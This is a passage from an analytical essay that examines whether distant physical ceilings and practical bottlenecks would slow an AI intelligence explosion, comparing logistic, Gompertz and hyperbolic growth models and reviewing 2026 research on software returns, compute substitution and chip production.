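The persuasion results are evidence against the idea that people are near the limit. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Experts in those settings were therefore well short of the best possible performance. The study does not directly test the prediction, though, because giving to charity isn't necessarily against a person's self-interest.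 It also doesn't show where the ceiling is, and AI might already be close to it. For example, if canvassers persuaded one person in ten and AI persuaded three in ten, no future system could persuade more than about 3.3 times as many people as the AI did.

Forecasting fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but was 20 points a year before that.

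AI caught up with the professionals quickly and then stayed level for two seasons. This could mean that both teams were close to a limit set by chance, or that AI was about to overtake the professionals. Later seasons should help to distinguish these explanations, because a real ceiling would keep the gap small however much the AI systems improved at other tasks. Averaging the two teams' forecasts would be another test. If the average consistently beat both teams, neither had reached the limit of what the available information allows.

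Mathematics has no comparable element of chance, and it is where AI has moved furthest beyond what people had managed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a whole year was four. Genewein and colleagues also mention an AI-constructed proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can produce infinite values in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Human mathematicians had worked on such problems for decades without solving them, and the AI results show that this was not because they had reached a ceiling on mathematical ability.

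The record does not show how much higher the ceiling is. It also doesn't separate intelligence from speed, because mathematicians might have found the same proofs after another few centuries of work. Mathematics is a favourable case for AI, since a computer can check a proof step by step, so the results are weak evidence about fields where it is hard to tell a good answer from a bad one.

Designing better AI is the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion, and Chalmers allows that it might improve without every other ability improving too. Much of AI design is programming and mathematics, where computers can often check the results, though judging which research is worth doing may be more like forecasting. A ceiling on how well machines can predict elections would do little to stop them from designing better machines, but it would limit what the resulting superintelligence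 could do.

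## Whether a distant ceiling slows growth before it is reached

When growth slows depends on the growth law, the formula that gives the growth rate at each level, and on how the ceiling enters that formula. A quantity can grow at full speed until it is just below its ceiling, or it can begin to slow while the ceiling is still twenty orders of magnitude away. Knowing the ceiling's height is therefore not enough to work out when growth will slow.

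In the examples below, A is the level, which starts at 1, and K is the ceiling. Unless stated otherwise, K is 10²⁰ and growth starts at one doubling a year. This ceiling is two orders of magnitude below the estimated headroom for effective compute on Earth, which is 22 orders of magnitude. Without a ceiling, a thousandfold rise would take 10.0 years, and a rise of ten orders of magnitude would take 33.2 years.

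### Logistic growth slows late

In logistic growth, the percentage rate is k(1 − A/K), where A is the current level, K is the ceiling, and k is the rate far below the ceiling. The slowdown depends only on A/K, the fraction of the ceiling already reached.

| Level as a share of the ceiling | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate as a share of k | 99% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
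| Total delay compared with exponential growth | 5 days | 8 weeks | 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

The delays in the last row are the same for any ceiling far above the starting level. A ceiling of 10²⁰ therefore delays a thousandfold rise by about half a nanosecond and a ten-billionfold rise by about five milliseconds. The full rise to the ceiling takes 66 doublings, and the growth rate stays at or above 90% of its original value through the first 63.

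This law suits a quantity that uses up a fixed stock, like bacteria feeding on the sugar in a dish. When they have eaten a hundredth of it, the other 99% is still there for the next generation. Sunlight is similar. A data centre that runs on a billionth of the sunlight reaching Earth leaves nearly all of it for the next one, so the limit on total sunlight hardly affects how fast the early data centres can multiply. (Building them may be slow for other reasons.)

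### Hyperbolic growth reaches the ceiling almost on schedule

Suppose now that A grows according to A′ = kA², where A′ is the growth per year, until it hits the ceiling and stops. Starting from 1, it reaches level A after (1/k)(1 − 1/A) years, and without a ceiling it would become infinite after 1/k years. With a ceiling of 1,000, growth therefore stops 99.9% of the way to the date when A would have become infinite.

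The ceiling has so little effect on the timing because a quantity growing hyperbolically stays low for nearly all of the time. It is below 2 times its starting level for half the time, below 10 times for 90% and below 100 times for 99%.

An abrupt stop is artificial, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests subtracting a braking term that starts out tiny and eventually dominates. Multiplying the growth by the logistic factor 1 − A/K does this. With the ceiling still at 1,000, the level reaches half the ceiling after 100.5% of the time that growth without a ceiling would take to become infinite, and 99% of the ceiling after 101%. If that time is four years, the level reaches 99% of the ceiling about 15 days after the four years end. The percentage growth rate keeps rising until the level is halfway to the ceiling, when it is 250 times the starting rate.

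According to Ord, a hyperbolic curve will probably stop fitting sooner than an exponential one, but not necessarily at a lower level. A forecaster who used the hyperbola would be roughly right about a several-hundredfold rise before the fourth year and wrong about everything after that.

### Gompertz growth slows from the start

The Gompertz curve gives sceptics a stronger argument. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz introduced it in 1825 to describe human mortality, and biologists later used it for populations. Its percentage growth rate is proportional to ln(K/A), where K is the ceiling and A is the current level. If the ceiling is twenty orders of magnitude above the starting level, each order of magnitude of growth lowers the rate by 5% of its starting value. After three orders the rate is 85% of its starting value, and after ten it is half, even though the level is still only a ten-billionth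 of the ceiling.

| Years to rise by | 3 orders of magnitude | 10 orders | 15 orders | 19 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, no ceiling | 10.0 | 33.2 | 49.8 | 63.1 |
| Logistic | 10.0 | 33.2 | 49.8 | 63.3 |
| Gompertz | 10.8 | 46.1 | 92.1 | 199 |

So a very distant ceiling can slow growth long before growth reaches it, but the early effect is small. A thousandfold rise takes ten months longer than it would without a ceiling. That delay is too small to support Claim B, which requires growth to slow before machines are far beyond humans. The delay also depends on how distant the ceiling is. The thousandfold rise would take 13.8 years if the ceiling were only six orders of magnitude up, and 10.1 years if it were a hundred orders up.

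A search through a limited number of ideas could plausibly produce a Gompertz curve. In a simple example, exactly 66 improvements to AI software are possible, each would double performance, and researchers have the same chance each year of finding any one that remains. At first they find about one a year. Once they have found half, they find one every two years, because only half as many are left. The number of doublings still to come then shrinks by a constant percentage each year, which produces the Gompertz curve. This describes a search for ideas better than it describes the use of sunlight, so software and power supply might slow in different ways during the same explosion.

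(There are also curves in between. If the rate is proportional to 1 − (A/K)^θ, the curve is logistic when θ is 1 and approaches Gompertz as θ falls towards zero. Even at θ = 0.1, growth keeps 91% of its starting rate halfway through the twenty orders of magnitude.)

### Feedback against a hardening frontier

The example with 66 improvements leaves out the central idea of an intelligence explosion, because the researchers don't get any better at finding improvements. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models both effects together. These are the main variables:

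- **x** is research capability. It measures how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become, on a logarithmic scale, so equal steps in x mean equal percentage savings.
- **r** is the baseline productivity of research, without any help from better AI.
- **X** is the frontier, the highest capability that the current approach to AI can reach.
- **β** sets how steeply research gets harder on the way to X. The productivity of direct improvement falls as f(x) = (1 − x/X)^β.
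- **a** is the recursive gain, the proportional boost that a small rise in capability could give to later research.
- **χ**, between 0 and 1, is the share of that boost that survives testing, training and deployment.
- **τ** is the delay before an improvement starts to help with research.

Capability grows at a rate of r · f(x) · e^Φ, where Φ is the accumulated boost from the capability that existed τ earlier. Each small rise in x adds χa times its size to Φ, and it also makes the next improvement harder, at a rate σ = β/(X − x). Burtsev compares the two in a single ratio:

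R = χa/σ = χa(X − x)/β

Above 1, the boost outweighs the added difficulty, so a small improvement leads to larger ones, which Burtsev calls self-amplifying. Below 1, the effect of each improvement fades over successive rounds, although capability still rises.

With a = 6, χ = 1, β = 2 and X = 1, a rise of 0.01 in x at x = 0.5 makes research about 6% more productive and the next improvement about 4% harder, so R is 1.5 and progress speeds up. At x = 0.8, the same rise still makes research about 6% more productive but makes the next improvement about 10% harder, so R is 0.6 and progress slows.

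Burtsev's Proposition 2 generalises the example. It assumes that as capability x approaches a finite frontier X, the difficulty rate σ grows without limit while the realised gain χa stays below some fixed value. R is then a bounded number divided by one that grows without limit, so it falls to zero. Self-amplifying growth therefore ends before capability reaches the frontier.

The proposition does not imply that amplification ends early. If the whole boost gets through (χ = 1), amplification ends when the remaining distance X − x falls to β/a. This threshold does not depend on X, so moving the frontier further away extends the self-amplifying phase by the full amount of the move.

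Burtsev's simulations vary only the recursive gain, keeping the frontier at X = 1 and the difficulty at β = 2. The threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, is x = 0.5, and the threshold for superintelligence is x = 0.8. The second column gives the capability at which amplification ends, calculated from the formula for R.

| Recursive gain a | Amplification ends at x | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
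|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | never starts | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | never starts | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With the same ceiling X, the last step takes 72 years in one run and less than six months in another, so X alone does not determine how long the step takes. Even the run with a = 0.5, which never becomes self-amplifying, reaches superintelligence 22 years sooner than the run without feedback.

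The dates are weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, because Burtsev set the baseline to produce AGI in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys, and chose the gains to illustrate different outcomes. No one has yet measured a or β directly. The frontier is also specific to one research approach. A new architecture could raise X and start another self-amplifying phase, so Burtsev warns against reading the result as evidence of a final ceiling.

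Because x is logarithmic, f(x) depends on the share of the orders of magnitude that remain. With β = 1 and no feedback, the model is exactly the Gompertz curve. With β = 2, growth slows more, and a rise of three orders of magnitude under the 10²⁰ ceiling takes 11.7 years, while a rise of ten takes 66 years.

Feedback changes this a great deal. Ignore the delay, and suppose that each 1% rise in A makes research g% more productive. The percentage growth rate is then

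r · A^g · (share of the orders of magnitude remaining)^β

With β = 2, the growth rate keeps rising until about 0.87/g orders of magnitude remain.

| Feedback g | Orders of magnitude over which growth speeds up, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.1 |
| 0.1 | 11.3 |
| 0.05 | 2.6 |
| below 0.043 | none |

A distant ceiling of this kind slows growth early only if the feedback is weak. At a feedback strength of g = 0.05, the ceiling's slowing effect starts to dominate more than 17 orders of magnitude below the ceiling. At g = 1, which corresponds to hyperbolic growth, the slowing effect dominates only within the last order of magnitude.

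### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

*Recursive Criticality* uses illustrative numbers. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* tries to estimate the real values, though Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Their simulation starts when AI can fully automate AI research, which they define as replacing each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's computing power then stays constant, so all further progress comes from software. The results depend mainly on three parameters.

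| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Here r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. (It is unrelated to Burtsev's r.) If r is above 1, better AI more than makes up for the growing difficulty of research, and each doubling takes less time than the last. Specifically, a doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before it. The exponent p reflects the inefficiency of adding more researchers at once, and its median is 0.3. At the median values of r and p, the second doubling takes 3.4% less time than the first.

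If r stayed fixed above 1, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. To prevent this, Davidson and Houlden subtract the same amount from r after every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the limit. This assumption is Gompertz-like, in that r depends on the share of doublings that remain and starts falling with the first one. Progress speeds up only while r is above 1. If r starts at the median of 1.2, it falls to 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, after fewer than two of the eleven orders of magnitude. If it starts at 3.6, it falls to 1 72% of the way there, and if it starts at 0.4, progress slows from the outset.

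The assumed ceiling also lowers the starting value of r. Davidson and Houlden began with an estimate of 1.4 from research on computer vision. Several adjustments brought it to 1.7, including an increase because better training also makes models more capable and a decrease because computing power would no longer grow. They then subtracted 0.5 because they expected software to have come about three orders of magnitude closer, by 2030, to a limit some ten orders away. They expect a steady decline because returns diminish faster in most other fields than in software, and software may come to resemble those fields. That is a reasonable guess, but it isn't based on a measurement of how a limit affects research.

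The assumption makes very little difference at first but a large difference later. The next table applies their rule with the median values and a limit 40 doublings away, or twelve orders of magnitude. They estimate that software had recently been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to 11.4 days.

| Total gain in software | Days if returns stay at 1.2 up to the limit | Days if returns fall steadily to zero |
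|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold (10 doublings) | 98 | 104 |
| A millionfold (20 doublings) | 168 | 232 |
| A billionfold (30 doublings) | 217 | 855 |

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their rule could be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until software is close to the limit, or fall much earlier.

They ran the simulation many times with values drawn from the ranges above. A year of AI progress here means what better software and more computing power together have recently achieved in a year. The simulation gave the following chances of fitting several such years into a short period.

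| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so three years' worth of progress is a thousandfold increase. The more dramatic result needs both a distant limit and returns that stay favourable until software gets close to it. Davidson and Houlden consider this plausible but unlikely. Thirty years' worth of progress in a single year would need either about thirty orders of magnitude of headroom or a major change in how AI works.

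Allowing for the time needed to retrain models from scratch hardly changed the percentages. The guesswork behind the range for the limit is a more serious weakness.

### What moving the ceiling changes

Davidson and Houlden also varied the limit in their simulations and found that a more distant limit lets software speed up for longer and level off higher. The table applies the same rule to show the effects on size, early pace and top speed separately. It uses the median returns of 1.2 and a more favourable value of 2, and again assumes that the first doubling takes 11.4 days. Top speed is a multiple of the speed at the start of the simulation.

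| Doublings to the limit | Total possible gain | Days to a thousandfold gain, r = 1.2 | Top speed, r = 1.2 | Days to a thousandfold gain, r = 2 | Top speed, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | a million | 112 | 1.1 | 80 | 2.0 |
| 40 | a trillion | 104 | 1.2 | 77 | 3.8 |
| 80 | 10²⁴ | 101 | 1.3 | 76 | 13.5 |

Moving the ceiling from 20 doublings to 80 multiplies the total possible gain by 10¹⁸, but it shortens the first thousandfold gain by only 11 days at the median returns and 4 days at the higher ones. The initial speed-up matters far more than the ceiling over that range, because doubling the speed-up would halve all of these times.

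The top speed depends on both r and the distance to the limit. At r = 2, doubling the distance roughly squares the top speed, since software has twice as many doublings in which to accelerate. When returns are barely above 1, growth accelerates little even if the limit is very distant. At r = 1.2, a limit 80 doublings away allows a top speed only 30% above the initial speed.

A more recent estimate suggests they may well be that close. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how much research it does per unit of computing power. Both have to improve fast enough for software progress to keep accelerating with fixed computing power and staff. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for the first and 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) for the second. Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of the simulations.

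Tadepalli's model has no ceiling on the level of technology, so a ceiling cannot explain why progress failed to keep accelerating in the other 51%. Returns below 1 are enough to slow growth, although the level can keep rising for ever. If returns started at 1.07 and fell steadily to zero at a limit, as in Davidson and Houlden's rule, they would drop below 1 only 6.5% of the way there. That argument depends mostly on the low starting returns, and a sceptic could make it without mentioning physics.

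### The assumption behind an early slowdown

Anyone who argues that a distant ceiling causes an early slowdown must defend the claim that improvements get harder with the share of the orders of magnitude already used up, as in the Gompertz curve, rather than with the share of the ceiling already reached, as in the logistic curve. The difficulty must also rise steeply enough to overcome any feedback from better AI.

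The brake must be steep for a distant ceiling to slow early growth much. If the ceiling is twenty orders of magnitude above the starting level and growth begins at one doubling a year with no feedback, a brake with β = 1 lengthens the first thousandfold rise from 10.0 years to 10.8. Lengthening it to about 20 years takes a β of roughly 8. The growth rate would then have to fall by almost three quarters by the end of that rise, with 85% of the orders of magnitude still unused.

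None of the physical limits implies that growth must slow before reaching it. Software progress could still slow early if researchers find the easiest improvements first, the remaining ones are far harder, and new approaches don't replenish the supply of ideas.

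## Limits on pace that need no ceiling

Growth can be slow even without a ceiling. Rounds of improvement take time, some tasks are hard to speed up, research gets harder as it advances, and factories take years to build. Most of these limits come from present engineering or the supply of ideas, not from physics. They may loosen as technology improves, but over the next few orders of magnitude they matter far more than Landauer's bound.

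### Generation time

Smooth growth equations leave out the fact that AI improves in rounds. An AI system helps design its successor, which developers must train before it can work on the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of one round the generation time. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also builds in rounds. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A smooth equation describes this well enough because the steps are so short, but it is less reliable when each step takes months.

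If every round takes the same time, an infinite singularity is impossible, because only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, if each round adds the square of the current level, a level of 2 grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The level would reach infinity in a finite time if it grew continuously under the same rule.

Ord proves that growth in rounds reaches infinity in a finite time only if it meets two conditions:

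- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Rounds of six months, three months, six weeks and so on meet the first condition, because together they take one year. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly to meet it. Their total passes five years at the 83rd round and ten years at the 12,367th, and grows without limit.

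Bigger gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. If the nth round takes 1/n years, there is no infinite singularity, even if each round multiplies the level A by 2^A. There is one if the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, even if that round adds only 1/n to A, though it takes about a century. A shrinking doubling time is therefore not enough evidence of an infinite singularity. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is explosive, but Ord points out that this pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity.

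### A floor on generation time

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Once they reach a minimum, growth becomes linear if each generation adds the same amount, or exponential if each adds the same percentage. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible.

The doubling series described earlier shows roughly how large the effect is. In that series, computing speed first doubles after two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table applies the same series, but with a minimum length for each doubling.

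| Shortest possible round | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years to a trillionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 day | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 1 week | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 month | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| 3 months | 5.3 | 12.8 |

A three-month floor on each round delays the thousandfold gain by only 15 months, because the first two rounds take three years with or without it. It delays the trillionfold gain by almost nine years. If growth were linear, with each three-month round adding the starting speed instead of doubling the current speed, a thousandfold gain would take about 250 years.

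Ord describes an explosion with a floor as having four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

Acceleration ends in the third phase, possibly long before the ceiling has any effect, but growth remains fast. Even if AI only sped up research by a constant factor of ten, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

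The floor depends on which part of AI is improving. A system can redesign its scaffold, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes months. Developing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. Ord judges that the fastest loop is probably also the weakest, since a model that keeps rewriting its scaffold without changing itself is likely to run out of improvements soon. If so, the speed of the fastest loop is a poor guide to the speed of the whole process.

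Physics sets a minimum time for every round, but these durations are far above it. They reflect how people currently build AI systems and chips.

### Tasks that cannot be sped up

Thorstad argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Suppose a round of research takes 100 days. AI can speed up 90 days of the work without limit, but the rest still takes 10 days. If AI makes the 90-day part s times faster, the whole round becomes 1/(0.1 + 0.9/s) times faster.

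| Speed-up of the first nine tenths | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days per round | 55 | 19 | 10.9 | 10.1 | 10 |
| Speed-up of the whole | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |

The arithmetic is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Thorstad's. A bottleneck of this kind ends the acceleration but leaves the process running ten times faster than before. At ten times its recent growth rate, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in less than four months. The speed-up would be limited to a factor of two only if half of the original time could not be shortened at all.

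The bottleneck can also shrink. In Tadepalli's model, better technology reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. If that share falls by 0.5% for each 1% improvement in technology, a fourfold improvement halves it. In the example above, halving the slow part from 10 days to 5 would raise the maximum speed-up from tenfold to twentyfold. The model covers only AI's ability to replace human thinking, so it can't be used to determine whether a shortage of computing power would hold up research.

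Some bottlenecks appear only after a period of rapid progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that needs two algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. At first the whole system gets much more efficient. But as the improved algorithm's compute use shrinks towards zero, the other algorithm accounts for nearly all the remaining compute, and progress stalls. They call this a growth spurt. A low ceiling on one component can have the same effect. If the code that runs calculations on a chip is 50% efficient, it can improve by at most a factor of two. A few months of accelerating progress would therefore be weak evidence that the acceleration will last.

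Which tasks will resist automation is an engineering question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are no empirical data on it. The paper cites theoretical work in which automation can overcome the bottlenecks if it advances fast enough in both software and hardware.

### Computing power for experiments

AI research needs both ideas and experiments, and experiments require chips. Automation could increase the supply of ideas enormously while the number of chips hardly changes. Whether research would then stall depends on how well thinking can substitute for computing power.

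Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If L is the amount of research labour and K is the computing power for experiments, a standard formula for the total research effort, with equal weights on the two, is

F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is above 1, more labour can make up for scarce computing power. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits the total, however much there is of the other. The table shows what happens if labour grows a thousandfold and computing power stays the same. (For σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K times L.)

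| σ | Total research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times as much |
| 1 | 32 times as much |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much |
| 0 | No increase |

Two published estimates at opposite ends of this table come from the same paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they could estimate σ from how much the companies increased their use of it per employee. The result was 2.58, which suggests that labour is a good substitute for computing power.

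They then counted experiments close in size to the largest models, instead of raw computing power. Each such experiment needed more computing power as the largest models grew. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

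The dispute is therefore largely about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives several reasons why fixed computing power might not stop progress:

- Better software makes each experiment cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
- Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power.
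- Abundant AI labour could design better experiments, catch mistakes before they start and stop them as soon as the result is clear.
- Research could shift towards methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts and scaffolds.

The first reply fails if experiments must be close to the size of the largest models. Better software makes the largest training runs more efficient too, so a company that uses the gain to train a more capable model must also scale up its experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that the ratio between the experiments and the largest training runs doesn't change. The second reply helps more, but a fixed ability to extrapolate from runs a thousand times smaller gives only a one-time gain. To keep research accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. The last two replies are plausible, but nobody has measured how much they could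 save.

The data are too limited to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may use different definitions, but the gap between them shows how uncertain the ratio is.

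Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers or twice as many chips. Chan and colleagues also describe the evidence as mixed.

This bottleneck comes from the supply of chips, not from a law of physics. If it holds, research effort can grow no faster than the computing power available for experiments. The number of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes almost six years. Progress could be slower still if the largest training runs grew just as fast and experiments had to grow in proportion.

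### Research that gets harder

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the rest are harder. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Thorstad's closest example to AI comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies spent far more on research.

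This fall in research productivity is weaker evidence against an explosion than it may seem, because it took place over about 21 doublings of the number of transistors on a chip. Each doubling needed, on average, only about 14% more research than the one before. Whether that increase would stop an explosion depends on how fast the supply of research grows.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a simple model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. Once they have written enough papers, software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. In the first version of the model, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. In the second, each takes one and a half times as many.

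| AI researchers | Papers needed, first version | Months | Papers needed, second version | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both versions, but progress slows down only in the first. The number of researchers doubles each time, so progress slows only if the difficulty more than doubles. In the second version, the formula reaches infinity after eight months.

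Thorstad replies in advance that fishing-out is a feature of the problem, so it affects AI researchers as much as human ones, and that even a small decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds. Both points are correct, but a growing workforce also compounds. Over 20 doublings, an increase in difficulty of 14% each time makes research about 14 times harder, while a workforce that doubles each time grows a millionfold. (Chips are not a perfect example. Bloom's figures include spending on equipment, and a better chip design adds no AI researchers until someone has made the chips.)

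Diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. It depends on whether r, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles, is above 1. Eth and Davidson collect estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a type of optimisation problem), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Chan and colleagues report more recent estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At their average, progress would become ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared. But for two of the three areas, the 90% range includes values below 1.

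These estimates may also be too high, because they come from years when computing power grew rapidly, and some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on that growth. For a world with fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess from 1–4 to 0.5–2. This range allows either outcome, and most of the uncertainty is about how much past progress depended on extra chips.

Cunningham and colleagues use a different method to estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop before full automation. They calculate that progress would start to sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on a general index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% and think it has been rising.

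Software could still improve quickly over the next few orders of magnitude even if returns are well below 1. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. If the first doubling took one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in ten months and a thousandfold in nearly four and a half years. If it took six months, which is Eth and Davidson's estimate of the doubling time before automation, the thousandfold gain would take almost 27 years. The size of the initial speed-up therefore matters as much as the diminishing returns.

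### Training runs and signals

Davidson and colleagues consider it very unlikely that AI could go from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, because computing power is limited and training a leading model takes about three months. Such scenarios were once common in writing on the subject. Changes made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning or a better scaffold, take much less time, but their gains will eventually diminish.

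Eth and Davidson expect long training runs to delay an explosion but not prevent it, because developers can use some of each efficiency gain to make the next run shorter. In their example, when training becomes 30 times more efficient, developers use a factor of three to shorten the run and a factor of ten to train a larger system. If they could repeat this, a two-month run would shrink to 20 days, then to about a week, then to two days, and all the runs together would take less than three months, however many there were. But each repetition needs another 30-fold improvement, and four in a row multiply to almost six orders of magnitude. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of how far training runs can shrink in practice.

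The speed of light sets a minimum training time, but it is short. Each step of training needs the results of the last, so signals have to cross the data centre again and again. Light in an optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre. If, for illustration, a run had a million steps, and each step needed a thousand exchanges across a kilometre, one after another, the signals would spend 83 minutes in transit. Better chips could not reduce that time, but it is less than 1/1,500 of three months.

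Distance matters more when a run uses several sites. If the chips were 1,000 kilometres apart, the same exchanges would take 58 days. Developers could cut this delay back to 83 minutes by keeping frequent exchanges within each site and making only one long-distance exchange per step. Light speed therefore has little effect on progress over the next few orders of magnitude unless training requires constant communication over long distances.

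### Factories and robots

Increasing the number of chips involves longer delays. Factories can begin printing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many AI chips as already exist would take about a year. New chip factories take years to build. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, would take if each round produced one doubling, none of the delays got shorter, and a factory took three years to build.

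| Process | Length of a round | What sets the length | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 3 months | Training methods, model size and number of chips | 2.5 years |
| Making as many chips as already exist | 12 months | Factory capacity | 10 years |
| Building new chip factories | 3 years | Construction and specialised machines | 30 years |
| Fruit flies multiplying | 1.2 days | Biology | 12 days |

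The last row is based on Davidson and colleagues' comparison with fruit flies. A fly grows from egg to adult in about a week, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could in principle become 202 in eight days, with a brain in each new fly. If robots could build everything needed for chip production, including more robots, output could grow in a similar way, because twice as many robots could build twice as much.

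Flies show that physics allows a small computing device to be copied within days. They are much weaker evidence about chip factories, since a fly's brain can't run whatever software people choose, and a chip that can may take longer to make. On the other hand, evolution probably didn't produce the fastest possible way to copy a computer. Factories take years to build today because of how industry now works, but nobody has shown that robots could build them in days.

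Davidson and colleagues argue that the slowest process need not hold back all the others. AI would speed up the shortest loops first, and the resulting progress could help shorten the longer ones. They also find a less smooth scenario fairly plausible, in which software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down. Further growth has to wait for better chips and new factories, so it starts slowly and becomes extremely fast only later.

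## Whether physical limits are slowing AI now or soon will

Most predictions that physics will soon slow AI are about silicon chips, electricity or money. A shortage of any of these could still slow progress. The published measurements up to early December 2026 show progress continuing or speeding up. They don't rule out a slowdown in the next few years, but money is a more likely cause than physics.

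### The fading of Moore's law

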